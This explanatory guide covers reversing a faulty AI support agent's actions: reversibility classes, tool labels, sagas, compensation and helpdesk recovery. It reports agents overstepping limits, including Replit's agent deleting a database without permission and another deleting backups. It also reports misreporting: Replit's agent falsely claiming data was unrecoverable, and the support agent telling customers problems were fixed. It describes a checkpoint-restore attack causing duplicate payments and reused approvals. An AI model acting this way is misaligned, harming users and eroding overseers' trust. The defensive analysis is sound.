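| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the consequence or compensate for it | Sending one customer's invoices to another | Never act without explicit authorisation |

An action takes the highest class that applies to any of its effects, and an unclassified tool counts as R4. Changes to access or credentials are at least R3, even when they are easy to reverse.

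Deliberately sending content to an outsider is R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message. But when a notification is only a side effect of another change, Waghmare and Sufi classify the change and ignore the notification. So closing a ticket could be R1 even if the helpdesk automatically notifies the customer. This fits poorly with their requirement that no outsider has seen the change, and they acknowledge that a reviewer who counts notifications may choose a higher class.

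The scale has no class for a call whose outcome is unknown, because each class describes what happens when a call succeeds as requested. Staff should find out whether those calls took effect before compensating for anything. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of a payment that receives no confirmation. If the payment never went through, refunding it gives money away.

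### Rival taxonomies and the sent email

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four classes: idempotent, reversible, compensable and irreversible. It uses "idempotent" for actions that change nothing outside the agent, like those in R0, although the word normally describes an action that has the same effect whether it is performed once or twice. None of the classes is equivalent to R3, so a repair that needs another company's help does not clearly fit any of them.

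The two taxonomies also disagree about email. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which covers agents that click and type in ordinary applications, likewise treats a mistaken notification as something a cancellation message can offset. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, either message is R4 if it went to outsiders.

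The disagreement is about whether a correction is good enough, and that depends on what the recipient did before it arrived. Trofimov and Novikov describe a supplier who acts on an offer before the sender withdraws it. Withdrawing the offer doesn't undo the purchases or commitments the supplier has already made. If the support agent wrongly told a customer that her problem was fixed and the firm corrects this within an hour, she has probably lost nothing. No correction would help if the agent had sent her invoices to a stranger.

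R4 covers both emails, which is sensible for deciding whether an agent may send them unsupervised but unhelpful for cleaning up afterwards, because an employee might take "irreversible" to mean that there is nothing left to do. The firm should therefore note beside each R4 entry whether a correction is worthwhile, and record the entry as "corrected" once someone has sent it, never as "undone". *Task-State Governance* includes a similar design for a rollback screen, which marks the effects that the software can't offset so that users don't think everything has been undone.

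Staff need more information for repairs than any single scale can provide. Trofimov and Novikov point out that whether staff can reverse an action is separate from whether they can safely repeat or reorder it. Adding a £10 credit twice costs the firm £20, while deleting the same record twice does no more damage than deleting it once.

### Measuring reversibility with a number

Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio for a task:

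*ρ* = (available tools that are idempotent or reversible) / (all available tools)

Suppose the support agent has six tools. Two read tickets and accounts, two close tickets and change settings, and two send emails and issue refunds. Under this taxonomy, the first four are idempotent or reversible, so *ρ* = 4/6, or about 0.67.

The ratio is based on the number of tools, not on how often the agent uses each one. Over the weekend the agent closed 300 tickets, sent 300 emails and changed 40 accounts, so only 340 of its 640 changes, or 53%, were of a reversible type. Zhai and colleagues infer that a run of *n* actions will include, on average, at least (1 − *ρ*)*n* actions with unavoidable costs, but this is true only if the agent uses its costly tools at least in proportion to their number. The ratio can help a firm compare two designs before launch, but a firm estimating its clean-up work should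 count the actions in the record.

Their experiments partly support the ratio. A user changed the instructions midway through a task, and the agent had to compensate for earlier actions that now conflicted with them. An AI judge compared its results with those of an agent that had known the final instructions from the start. On a five-point scale, the gap was 0.19 points when every tool was reversible or idempotent. It rose to 0.77 at a ratio of 0.75, but narrowed to 0.68 at 0.5 and 0.44 at 0.25. The tools were simulated, so no real recipient could react to a message.

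Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, replace classes with a score between 0 and 1 that software calculates before each action. A person first describes how to reverse each tool and assigns a weight, *w*, for confidence in that description:

- If another tool reverses the action exactly, the score is *w*.
- If the action is reversible only under some condition, the score is *w* while the condition holds and 0 otherwise.
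- If someone can compensate for the action at a loss *l*, the score is *w*(1 − *l*).
- If the action uses up something irreplaceable or sends a message outside, the score is 0.

A sequence receives the score of its weakest step, and the software blocks any sequence scoring below 0.80. For example, a cancellable booking with *w* = 0.95 and a 10% loss scores 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, which passes. Adding a confirmation email reduces the sequence's score to 0.

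A graded score can distinguish a cheap cancellation from an expensive one, which a single "compensable" class can't. But it combines the loss from reversing an action with uncertainty about that loss. A score of 0.81 could mean that reversal is certain to lose 19% of the action's value, or that it would lose nothing, though the person who described the action isn't sure. Staff would accept the loss in the first case but investigate in the second. Scoring a sequence of actions by its least reversible step is also too crude for a clean-up, because the firm can still cancel the booking after the email has been sent.

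The evidence for POLAR is mixed. Kang and colleagues tested six models on airline, retail and telecoms tasks, and POLAR improved the average score in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type. In a separate airline test, a version that blocked almost every change improved the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. The benefit may therefore have come from making a weak agent do less. The researchers also didn't carry out the reversals that POLAR proposed, so the tests can't show whether those reversals work.

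### What the tool registry contains

Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to tools. They labelled 333 tools R0, 31 R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 R4. Of the 203 tools that change something, 57% are R4.

The registry counts each tool once, regardless of how often agents call it, and labels it by its broadest effect, so that percentage does not estimate how many of an agent's changes are irreversible. The labels are also drafts that the researchers prepared with AI assistance.

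A firm could avoid this labelling work if the tools already carried reliable labels. MCP lets developers attach hints to a tool, such as whether it only reads data, can destroy data or interacts with outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi found comparable hints for 481 of their tools and converted them into classes. These classes differed from the registry's for 118 tools, about a quarter. They were higher for 85 tools and lower for 33.

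In 81 of those 85 cases the higher class was R4, because the conversion assigns R4 to any tool that interacts with outside systems and lacks a read-only hint. This caution would mostly cause delays. The lower classes are more worrying because, for 20 tools, the hints would have let an agent act without approval where the registry required it. Ten of these were R4 tools that the hints marked as read-only. All 13 of the R2 tools with comparable hints were among the 118, since MCP has no hint for compensation.

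Most tools have poorer hints than those in this collection. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, tried to start 400 randomly chosen servers. On the 195 that worked, 58.8% of the 2,766 tools had no hints, compared with 41.5% in a hand-picked set. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools on remotely hosted servers and found that only 12.9% had a meaningful label for whether they were destructive. Even when a tool has a complete set of hints, its developer wrote them without knowing what backups the firm keeps or who reads its tickets.

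### What the reviewer's disagreements reveal

Sufi also reviewed a sample of 150 draft labels with AI assistance. He left two tools unrated for lack of evidence. Of the other 148, he agreed with the draft label on 75, chose a higher class for 67 and chose a lower class for six.

| Draft class | Tools rated | Same class | Higher | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
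| R2 | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 | 0 | 4 |
| **Total** | **148** | **75** | **67** | **6** |

He agreed with the draft on 58 of the 68 tools at the two ends of the scale, but on only 17 of the 80 in the middle three classes. Of the 31 tools that the draft called restorable, he accepted one.

Waghmare and Sufi attribute the differences partly to assumptions about whether outsiders see a change, who can reverse it and whether to allow for failures. A tool's description rarely settles these questions. "Update file" might be R1 in a folder with version history and R4 in one without. R0 and R4 are easier to assign because reading a record usually changes nothing and publishing a secret is permanent almost anywhere. A firm can therefore use a general registry to find the actions that probably need no repair, but it should check every R1, R2 or R3 label against its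 own systems.

The review is weak evidence about how many labels are right. Sufi is a co-author of the paper, and for 139 of the 148 ratings he approved an AI model's proposals in batches. Some proposals were wrong, such as an R0 label for a browser search tool that has an option to save the results to a file. The sample also deliberately included every R1 and R2 tool. Weighting the results by each class's size in the registry would raise the match from 51% to about 74%, but neither figure measures accuracy, because nobody has established the correct labels.

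### Whether the classes reduce requests for approval

Classifying actions might reduce the number that people have to approve. To test this, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs from two public test suites, AgentDojo and tau²-bench, and counted how often different rules would have paused the agent. All the runs used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The agent did ordinary tasks in 1,209 runs, and in the other 949 the testers had planted malicious instructions in material it read.

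A simple rule requiring approval before every change would have produced 1,895 requests in the ordinary runs. A session-aware rule takes account of what the agent has already done. Once the agent has read any data, this rule treats every action that could send data outside as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. It would have produced 1,904 requests, nine more than the simple rule.

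The session-aware rule did better against attacks. The attacker succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could link 29 of them to a particular action. The session-aware rule would have paused the agent before that action in all 29, and the simple rule in 18. The session-aware rule caught the other 11 only because it treated retrieving a web page as a possible leak, which is reasonable because an agent can put customer data into the web address it uses. When the researchers treated retrieving web pages as ordinary reading, the session-aware rule caught the same 18 as the simple rule and made 1,891 requests.

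A recording can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal, or whether a tired employee would have approved the attack anyway. If a firm stores a reversibility class with each entry in the action record, staff who have to clean up can see immediately which actions were classed as reversible. That is a better reason to adopt the classes than the hope of fewer interruptions, which this evidence doesn't justify.

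### Why reversibility is different from severity

Whether an action can be reversed doesn't determine how serious it is. If the support agent sends a customer a second thank-you email, the firm can't recall it but has no reason to try. Switching off payment reminders for the firm's largest customer is easy to reverse, but if this leaves the firm short of cash for a week, it may miss payroll. Waghmare and Sufi make the same point about compensable actions, which can hurt people before anyone compensates them.

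Confusing the two can also block useful work. In the retail tests, POLAR often stopped agents from processing returns and exchanges because it scored these actions 0. Customers can have good reasons for requesting them, and Kang and colleagues suggest that blocking them may explain the lower retail scores.

The repair list should have separate columns for reversibility and severity. Staff can use the reversibility column to see which kind of repair is possible, and the severity column to help decide what to repair first and what to leave alone.

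### Why the same action can change class

The arguments of a call, which are the details the agent supplies with it, can change its class. The support agent's "update account" tool might switch off reminders, which is R1, or change who can log in, which is R3. Waghmare and Sufi's software has rules that lower a tool's class for particular arguments, and they advise writing these rules narrowly. For example, a database command that begins with "SELECT" normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes something. The software assigned the expected class in all 738 of their checks, but the researchers derived the expected classes from the rules themselves, so the result can't show that the rules are right.

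Whether an action can be undone may change over time. If the firm holds outgoing emails before sending them, each one becomes R4 only when the hold ends. A file edit is restorable only until the firm deletes the saved copy. Later work by other people can also make a previously safe restoration harmful, as Waghmare and Sufi confirmed in experiments with files, Git and SQLite.

Whether a message can be undone depends as much on who has read it as on what it says. A comment on a ticket may be reversible while only support staff can see it, but not after the customer has read it. Reversibility can also depend on the software. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unsaved text and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored text from a plain text box, but Safari did not, and none of the three restored text from a rich-text editor.

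Staff should therefore classify each action again when they begin the clean-up. For the invoicing firm, some classes would have changed between the weekend and Monday morning:

| What the agent did | Class at the time | Class on Monday | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off reminders, with none due before Wednesday | R1 | R1 | Nobody has missed a reminder |
| Switched off reminders, with one due on Sunday | R1 | R2 | The firm can send the reminder late, with an apology |
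| Closed a ticket, after which the customer cancelled her contract | R1 | R3 | Somebody has to persuade her to come back |
| Emailed a customer that her problem was fixed | R4 | R4 | She has the email, but a correction may still help |

When actions are equally serious, staff should start with those that are about to become harder to undo. For example, they should deal with an account that has a reminder due at noon on Monday before one with nothing due until Wednesday.

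## Rolling back: saved states, transactions and compensating actions

Staff can undo an agent's actions by restoring a saved copy of what it changed, discarding changes still waiting for approval, or running a compensating action for each step the agent completed. Saved copies and approval queues must exist before the agent acts. Staff can write compensating actions afterwards, but this takes longer and a badly written one adds to the damage.

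### Restoring a saved state

Restoring a saved state takes five steps:

1. Before the agent changes an item, the harness copies it and notes its revision number.
2. After a fault, an engineer stops the agent, so that it can't repeat the change, and copies the item as it is now.
3. The engineer checks whether anyone else has changed the item since the agent did.
4. If nobody has, the engineer writes the old copy back. Otherwise, the engineer has to combine the old copy with the later changes.
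5. The engineer confirms that the agent's change has gone and that everyone else's changes are still there.

Small copies are safer to restore than large ones. If the invoicing firm restored Friday's backup of its whole customer database, it would bring back the payment reminders in all 40 accounts but lose every invoice and address that customers had entered since. The firm could instead load the backup into a separate database and copy only the 40 reminder settings from it.

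According to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, the security company Rubrik released a "rewind" feature in August 2025 that uses snapshots to reverse an agent's changes to files, databases, configurations and code repositories. Rubrik's Devvret Rishi warned that bank transfers and actions outside a company's own systems are harder to undo.

### Keeping other people's later work

Restoring an old copy can erase other people's later changes, such as the tax number that one customer corrected on Sunday. Waghmare and Sufi tested whether software can avoid this. They had a tool edit a text file, sometimes made a later edit themselves, and then tried to remove the tool's edit in three ways:

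| Later edit | Restore the whole copy | Restore only if the file is unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restored the file | Restored the file | Restored the file |
| In another paragraph | Erased the later edit | Left the file alone | Removed the tool's edit and kept the later one |
| On the same line | Erased the later edit | Left the file alone | Left the file alone |

They repeated each test on four versions of the file and got the same result every time. When the software left the file alone, it made no repairs, but it also destroyed nothing, and a person could decide what to do.

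A three-way merge uses the original file, the agent's version and the current version. The software compares the original with the agent's version to find what the agent changed, then the agent's version with the current one to find what everybody else has changed since. If the two sets of changes don't overlap, it can reverse the agent's and keep the rest.

Edits that don't overlap can still conflict in meaning. Suppose the agent changed a price in a quotation, and a colleague then recalculated the total further down the page. A merge would restore the old price but keep the new total, which would be wrong. Somebody should read a merged document before it goes to a customer.

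Waghmare and Sufi found similar problems in Git, which programmers use to store successive versions of their code. Each saved version is called a commit, and a standard command undoes the latest one. When a contributor had saved work after the agent, this command removed the contributor's commit from the project's history and left the agent's in place. The contributor's file was still on disk, but anyone who assumed the latest commit was the agent's would have undone the wrong one.

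In the clearest example, the agent created a table in SQLite, a small database, and somebody later added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state, so a check against the original would have passed even though the row was lost.

A conditional update avoids this kind of loss. The database makes the change only if the item is still as the agent left it. For account 1127, where the agent's change produced revision 89, the firm could run:

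```
UPDATE accounts
SET reminders = 'on', revision = revision + 1
WHERE id = 1127 AND revision = 89
```

If somebody has changed the account since, the revision number no longer matches and the command does nothing. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, such a conditional update restored a value that nobody had touched and did not overwrite one that somebody had changed.

Checking the revision number would hold up the repair for the customer who corrected her tax number on Sunday, even though her correction has nothing to do with reminders. Checking only that the reminders are still off would let her repair through, but it would also switch reminders back on for a customer who had turned them on and then off again herself. It is better to check the revision number and have staff look at the few accounts that fail.

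These experiments show that a rollback can destroy later work, but they don't show how often this happens in practice. Waghmare and Sufi chose the cases deliberately, used small files on their own machines, and never had anyone save a change during a rollback.

### Two deleted databases

A saved copy helps only if it survives the fault and somebody knows it exists. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the entrepreneur community SaaStr, wrote that Replit's coding agent had deleted a database without permission. The agent told him that nobody could restore it. Patrick Purvis, a spokesperson for Replit, told IT Brew that the agent had made this up and that the platform's checkpoints reversed the deletion. Replit then changed the agent to search the company's documentation before answering such questions.

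A user who believes an agent's claim that data is lost may start rebuilding the database by hand, and may overwrite something an engineer could have recovered. The user should instead stop making changes and ask the platform's support staff what copies exist.

In April 2026, an agent reportedly deleted production data together with its backups. A company cannot restore a saved state after such a deletion unless another copy exists elsewhere, so it should keep backups in a separate account and give the agent no credentials for that account. An engineer can test this by trying to delete a dummy backup with the agent's credentials and confirming that the attempt fails.

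### Holding changes until someone accepts them

Discarding a change that hasn't taken effect is much easier than reversing one that has. Database transactions let a program discard changes before they take effect. The program opens a transaction, makes several changes that other users can't yet see, checks them, and then either commits them all together or cancels them all.

If the billing agent's refund and the invoice's status were in the same database, a transaction would prevent anyone from stopping the agent between the two steps. But the money moves through an outside payment provider, which the firm's database can't control. Two-phase commit extends transactions across several systems by requiring each one to guarantee that it will complete its part before any of them does. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) points out that this requires more coordination and can leave agents blocked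 while the outcome is uncertain. A payment provider is also unlikely to take part.

Transactions are also too short for most clean-up work. While one is open, the database may stop other people from changing the same records, so the firm couldn't leave it open over a weekend. Even if a database supports transactions, staff may not be able to cancel an agent's changes. When Waghmare and Sufi used a tool to update SQLite, the tool committed each change before reporting back, so a later command to cancel couldn't undo it.

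A staging area can hold changes for longer. The agent writes its proposed changes to a draft folder, a separate branch of the code or a list, and a person or a program decides which to apply. CJ Combs of the consultancy Columbus told IT Brew about a cleaning company that uses an agent to decide whether each job-completion form should update an existing record or create a new one. Because the agent could overwrite a good record and so affect someone's pay, Combs added a second agent that puts new records in a temporary store and notifies an employee, who can reverse a mistake.

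If the invoicing firm had held all its agent's changes until Monday, staff could have deleted them and had nothing to repair. But every customer with a genuine request would have waited all weekend. A better design would hold only the changes to account settings. A reviewer on Monday would have seen 40 customers about to lose their payment reminders, which looks wrong at a glance.

Software that stages changes should also check each proposed change against the current record before applying it, because a proposal written on Saturday may be out of date by Monday. The agent needs to see its own pending proposals too, or it may keep making the same ones.

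### Sagas

A saga suits a task that involves several systems, each of which makes its change permanent immediately. Chang and Geng credit the idea to Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem, who published it in 1987. The designer divides the task into steps *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ and pairs each step *T*ᵢ with a compensating action *C*ᵢ. If step *T*ⱼ fails, the program runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order, from *C*ⱼ₋₁ to *C*₁.

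```
finished = empty list

for each step, in order:
    log that the step is starting
    run the step
    if it succeeded:
        add the step and its result to finished
    else:
        for each entry in finished, latest first:
            run its compensation, using the saved result
            log whether the compensation worked
        stop
```

For example, an agent books a flight, then a hotel, then a train. If the train booking fails, the program cancels the hotel and then the flight. It needs the saved results because it can't cancel a booking without the confirmation number.

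The pseudocode assumes that a failed step did nothing, which isn't always true. *How we built saga rollbacks for Cloudflare Workflows* (Kavitha, Malden and Venceslau) gives the example of a step that fails after the payment provider has charged a card but before the step can return the charge number. Cloudflare's software therefore runs the failed step's compensation too. That compensation has to handle a missing result, perhaps by checking with the provider whether a charge exists.

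A saga also starts undoing steps only when one fails. All 300 of the support agent's ticket closures succeeded as far as the software could tell, so a saga would not have undone any of them. In a clean-up like this, a person has to start the rollback and choose which actions to compensate, using the action record in place of the saga's list of finished steps.

Undoing the agent's steps in reverse order is usually right because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If the agent created a sub-account for a customer and then moved three invoices into it, staff have to move the invoices out before they delete the sub-account.

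But reverse order is wrong for the customer whose reminders the agent switched off. The agent closed her ticket, switched off her reminders and then emailed her. In reverse order, the firm would first send her a correction saying that her reminders were back on, and only then try to switch them on. If that failed, she would have received two false emails. The correction has to come last because it describes the other repairs.

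Urgency can also justify undoing changes in a different order. If the agent made a folder of invoices public and then relabelled 200 tickets, the firm should make the folder private at once and restore the labels later. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern*, a guide for software developers, likewise recommends starting with the data store most sensitive to inconsistencies, and notes that some compensations can run in parallel.

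### When compensations fail

A compensation is an ordinary action in a live system, so it can fail. Suppose the firm needs one compensation for each of the 40 accounts, and each succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that all 40 succeed is 0.98^40, or about 45%. If the firm retries each failure once and the retry is also independent, a compensation fails 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of the time. The probability that all 40 succeed is then 0.9996^40, or about 98%.

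Real failures are rarely independent. The administration panel may be down, the technician's token may have expired, or 40 requests at once may exceed the panel's limit. In the extreme case, one shared cause would block every compensation 2% of the time, and an immediate retry would fail too. The other 98% of the time, all 40 would succeed without retries. The technician should therefore try one account first, and look for a shared cause before retrying a whole batch.

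Compensations also have to be safe to repeat, since a technician can't always tell whether one worked. Switching reminders on twice does no harm, but repeating a £5 credit after a timeout could pay the customer twice. To prevent this, the program should attach the same reference, such as the account number and the date of the fault, to every attempt so that the payment system can detect a repeat. Kavitha and colleagues use one such reference for the original payment and another for its reversal.

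The program also needs a rule for compensations that keep failing. Cloudflare Workflows stops without running the rest. The recovery system in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* also ends its rollback and returns an error. Stopping makes sense when the remaining compensations depend on the failed one, but the 40 accounts are independent. If each compensation had a 98% chance of success and there were no retries, the program would repair about 27 accounts on average if it stopped at the first failure and about 39 if it continued. The firm should let it continue and pass the failures to a person.

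### Who writes the compensating actions

Someone has to specify which action reverses another, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". In Cloudflare Workflows, the developer writes each compensating action next to the step it reverses. According to Cloudflare's *Rollback support now available in Workflows*, these actions have their own retry and time limits, and the software reports separately on whether the rollback succeeded. This design is the easiest to check because a colleague can read each step and its compensating action before anything runs. However, Cloudflare has not published test results for it, and it doesn't suit an agent that chooses its steps as it goes.

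RAC is designed for such agents. When a task fails, it first retries, then looks for another tool that could do the job, and finally compensates for everything in its log. The developer can supply the compensating actions, or a tool's maker can name one in the tool's description. If neither does, an AI model chooses one.

SagaLLM relies more heavily on AI models. According to *Robust Agent Compensation*, it uses them to write the program that carries out the plan, find each compensating action and work out what information that action needs. STRATUS, a group of agents that repair faults in cloud services, has a dedicated undo agent, according to the online AI Agent Knowledge Base.

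| System | Who supplies the compensation | What it was tested on | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | Mostly an AI model | Four simulated planning problems | Replanned correctly after a traffic alert |
| STRATUS | An undo agent | Two suites of cloud faults | At least 1.5 times the success of earlier agents |
| RAC | The developer, the tool's maker or an AI model | Customer-service and planning tasks | Cleaned up a failed group booking in two of three runs |
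| Cloudflare Workflows | The developer | No published tests | None |

The results aren't comparable, because the systems did different tasks. Chang and Geng's problems included getting guests to a wedding when an accident triples travel times near the airport. Claude 3.7, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o all made mistakes when they replanned. DeepSeek R1, for example, sent a driver to the airport after he had already arrived there. GPT-o1 found a workable schedule, though a cruder one than SagaLLM's. The test shows the value of keeping a reliable record of what has already happened, but it involved no real bookings, so it doesn't show that SagaLLM can undo them.

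*STRATUS* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to what decommissioning requires. Its central rule, Transactional No-Regression, lets the agents try a repair, undo it if it fails, and try another without getting stuck in a state they can't recover from. Chen and colleagues report that STRATUS fixed faults at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on the test suites AIOpsLab and ITBench. But these agents reversed their own recent repairs, while the invoicing firm has to reverse days-old changes that customers have already seen.

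*Robust Agent Compensation* offers the only direct comparison of RAC and SagaLLM. Perera and colleagues ran both systems on the same tasks with the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. On customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, both succeeded at least 97% of the time, but declining a task also counted as success if the system left no unwanted changes behind. RAC completed 99% of the telecoms tasks and SagaLLM completed 2%.

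The differences were larger for failures that the instructions didn't cover. In one problem, the machines the agent had to schedule were permanently broken. With no limit on its effort, SagaLLM replanned ten times and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it stopped. A rollback system that behaved like this in a live helpdesk would cause far more damage than the original fault.

In the problem most relevant to a clean-up, the agent had to book flights for three people, the third booking always failed, and the agent had to cancel the other two. RAC succeeded in two of three runs and SagaLLM in one. When Perera and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.4, a more capable model, both failed all three times. They attribute declines like this to invented information, though three runs are too few to be sure. Even so, failing to reliably cancel two simulated bookings is a poor result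 for a system that someone might trust with 40 customer accounts.

The comparison warrants caution, partly because three of the four researchers work for WSO2, the software company that develops RAC. They also couldn't get SagaLLM's published code to work, received no reply from its developers, and repaired the code themselves. Their paper gives two scores for RAC on the same dinner-planning problem with the same model, three successes out of three in one place and one out of three in another.

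RAC's design has two further weaknesses for decommissioning. First, it treats a tool with no known compensation as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this rule so that harmless actions, such as printing a line of text, wouldn't cause an error, but an email would also count as harmless if nobody had defined a correction for it. Second, RAC undoes everything in its log, so it would reverse the currency change that the customer wanted along with the lost reminders.

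The firm should therefore have a person approve each compensation and let an ordinary program carry it out. An AI model can still suggest compensations that the person might not have considered. For critical tasks in general, Avinash Rajeev of PwC similarly told IT Brew that he recommends scripts that follow known steps, log what they change, and write an "undo file" containing the original state or the exact action that would restore it. The firm can use this file to reverse its repairs if they turn out to be wrong.

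### When restoring an agent repeats its actions

Many harnesses save checkpoints of the agent, including its conversation and its place in the task, so that it can resume after a crash. Restoring a checkpoint returns the agent to an earlier state but doesn't undo its actions in the outside world. If the support agent emailed a customer at 14:07 and the harness then restored a checkpoint from 14:05, the agent would not remember the email and might send another.

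*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how someone could exploit this to steal money. A user asks an agent to send Bob $500. The agent generates a random reference number and makes the payment. A service that Bob controls then sends a faulty reply that crashes the agent, and the harness restores a checkpoint from before the payment. The agent pays again with a new reference number. The bank detects duplicates by comparing reference numbers, so it accepts the second payment, and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

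They tested this with the coding agent Claude Code, running the model Qwen3-32B and connected to a simulated bank. The agent made a duplicate payment in all ten runs where it was restored and in none of the ten runs where it wasn't. Ten runs are too few for a precise failure rate, but the comparison shows that restoring the agent caused the duplicates.

Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back a permission that the agent has already used. In another test, a manager gave the agent a single-use approval to delete one customer's data. An employee could then rewind the agent to just after the approval and tell it to delete a different customer's data. This worked in both attempts when the receiving service checked only that the approval was genuine, but failed when the service kept its own list of used approvals.

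Zheng and colleagues also found reports of related problems in 12 agent frameworks. CrewAI users described emails going out twice, users of the automation tool n8n described repeated charges, and a Cursor user found that undoing one agent's work also reverted the work of others. These are individual complaints, so they don't show how common the problems are.

ACRFence, the remedy they propose, would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible call. After a restore, an AI model would compare each new call with the log:

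- If the call has the same purpose as an earlier one, such as paying Bob $500, ACRFence returns the earlier result without paying again.
- If the call differs in a way that matters, such as a new recipient, ACRFence blocks it until someone confirms that the agent is starting a separate course of action.
- If the call would reuse a spent approval, ACRFence warns the agent before it tries.

The idea is sound, but Zheng and colleagues have not built or tested it. The comparing model could mistake a new action for a repeat, or a repeat for a new action. If the user really did owe Bob a second $500, ACRFence might suppress the payment and tell the agent that it had succeeded. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) goes further by measuring how five frameworks behave when they resume from a checkpoint, and it supplies a repair for the component that saves checkpoints.

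*DART* (2026) examines how to roll back one faulty step without losing finished work that came after it. It concludes that the software needs both checkpoints and an explicit rule for which rollbacks are acceptable.

Until such tools mature, the firm can take some simple precautions. Before restarting a restored agent, an engineer should clear its unfinished tasks and give it the record of what it has already done. The harness should also check whether a payment or email has already been sent before allowing the agent to send it. If the firm is retiring the agent, nobody needs to resume it, but anyone who opens a checkpoint to investigate should first disconnect the agent's tools.

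Restoring the agent may not even fix the original fault. Wang and colleagues judged that it would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs they studied. In 56 runs, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. The invoicing firm would have the same problem if it restored a checkpoint from late on Friday evening, because the agent would still have the faulty instructions and go back to closing tickets.

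## Undoing changes to tickets, messages and configurations

What staff can undo depends on the product where the agent made the change and on how quickly they act. If the invoicing firm uses Zendesk, a popular helpdesk, with its default settings, staff can reopen a ticket that the agent resolved on Saturday if they act on Monday, but not if they wait until Thursday.

### Reopening tickets

In Zendesk, staff mark a ticket as solved when they think they have finished with it, and an AI agent working through a staff login would do the same. An automation later closes the ticket, by default after four days, though an administrator can set any delay from one hour to 28 days. Zendesk's *What is the difference between a solved ticket and a closed ticket?* explains that a solved ticket can reopen but a closed one never can. Whoever runs the clean-up should therefore switch this automation off as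 soon as the agent has stopped.

Once a ticket has closed, staff need a follow-up ticket, a new ticket that refers to the old one. Zendesk creates one whenever a customer replies to a closed ticket, and *Creating and updating tickets* shows how a program can create one. According to Zendesk, a follow-up copies most of the original's fields but not its comments, priority or type. It also omits the group and assignee unless an administrator has chosen to keep them.

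The missing priority is easy to overlook, and Zendesk applies no response-time target to a ticket without one. A firm that created 300 follow-ups this way could have 300 customers waiting with no response deadline and nobody assigned to help them. The program should therefore fill in these fields. Before creating a follow-up, it should check whether the customer's reply has already created one.

According to Zendesk, administrators can still change a closed ticket's tags, subject, priority and some custom fields. Tagging the agent's closures as mistakes lets the firm exclude them from reports on how many problems it solved. The tag won't set off triggers or automations, because they don't act on closed tickets, according to Zendesk's *Can I edit a closed ticket to add information?*.

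### Restoring deleted and merged tickets

An agent with broad permissions may delete tickets as well as close them. Zendesk keeps deleted tickets for 30 days and says that restoring one brings it back exactly as it was. Archived tickets, which have been closed for more than 120 days, are harder to recover after deletion. They don't appear in the list of deleted tickets, so staff can restore them only through the API (the interface for other programs), and only if they know the ticket numbers. A firm that kept no record of the agent's actions may not have those numbers.

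Deleted items are harder to recover in Jira, Atlassian's system for tracking work. Atlassian's *Restore deleted work items in Jira Cloud using local backup files* explains that Atlassian's backups can't restore a single item and that a recycle bin is still only a feature request. The firm needs a copy it exported before the deletion. Without one, staff have to reconstruct the item from old notification emails, and the new item gets a different number. YouTrack, a similar product, lets administrators restore deleted items for a short period. After that, JetBrains, its developer, will look for them on request but doesn't guarantee it can recover everything.

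Merging tickets can be harder to undo than deleting them, because Zendesk makes merges permanent. The merged ticket closes, and its tags, priority and other fields don't carry over to the surviving ticket. By default, only its latest public comment does. If the tickets came from different customers, a merge can also disclose private information. Zendesk can copy the closed ticket's customer in on the surviving ticket, and that customer would then receive later replies about somebody else's account.

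Staff should remove her from the surviving ticket at once. They can then open a new ticket for her and copy in her earlier comments, which Zendesk keeps in the closed one. Other helpdesks may not. In TeamDynamix, a merge moves the source ticket's entries and attachments to the destination and then deletes the source, according to the University of Michigan's *Merging TeamDynamix Tickets*. Someone would have to read the combined ticket and separate the two conversations.

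### Response-time clocks and later replies

Many firms promise to answer or resolve a ticket within a set time, and the helpdesk runs a clock for each promise. The clocks behave differently when a ticket reopens:

| Product and clock | What happens when the ticket reopens |
|---|---|
| Zendesk, time to reply | A new target starts only if a customer's public comment reopens the ticket |
| Zendesk, time between updates | A new target starts only if a public comment from staff reopens it |
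| Zendesk, time to resolve | The clock continues from where it stopped and leaves out the time spent as solved |
| Jira, time to resolve | The clock resets by default |
| Jira, time to first response | The clock doesn't reset by default |

The Jira defaults come from Atlassian's *Measure Time to first response SLA for reopened issues*, which also explains how to change the second one.

In both products, the clocks can understate how long a customer has waited. Suppose a Zendesk ticket has an eight-hour target for resolution, and the agent wrongly marked it solved after two hours on Saturday. When staff reopen it on Monday, the clock still shows six hours left. If the agent posted its false "your problem is fixed" as a public comment, that probably also counted as a prompt reply, and the firm's performance report would make the weekend's service look good. During the clean-up, staff should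 ignore these clocks and first answer the customers who have waited longest.

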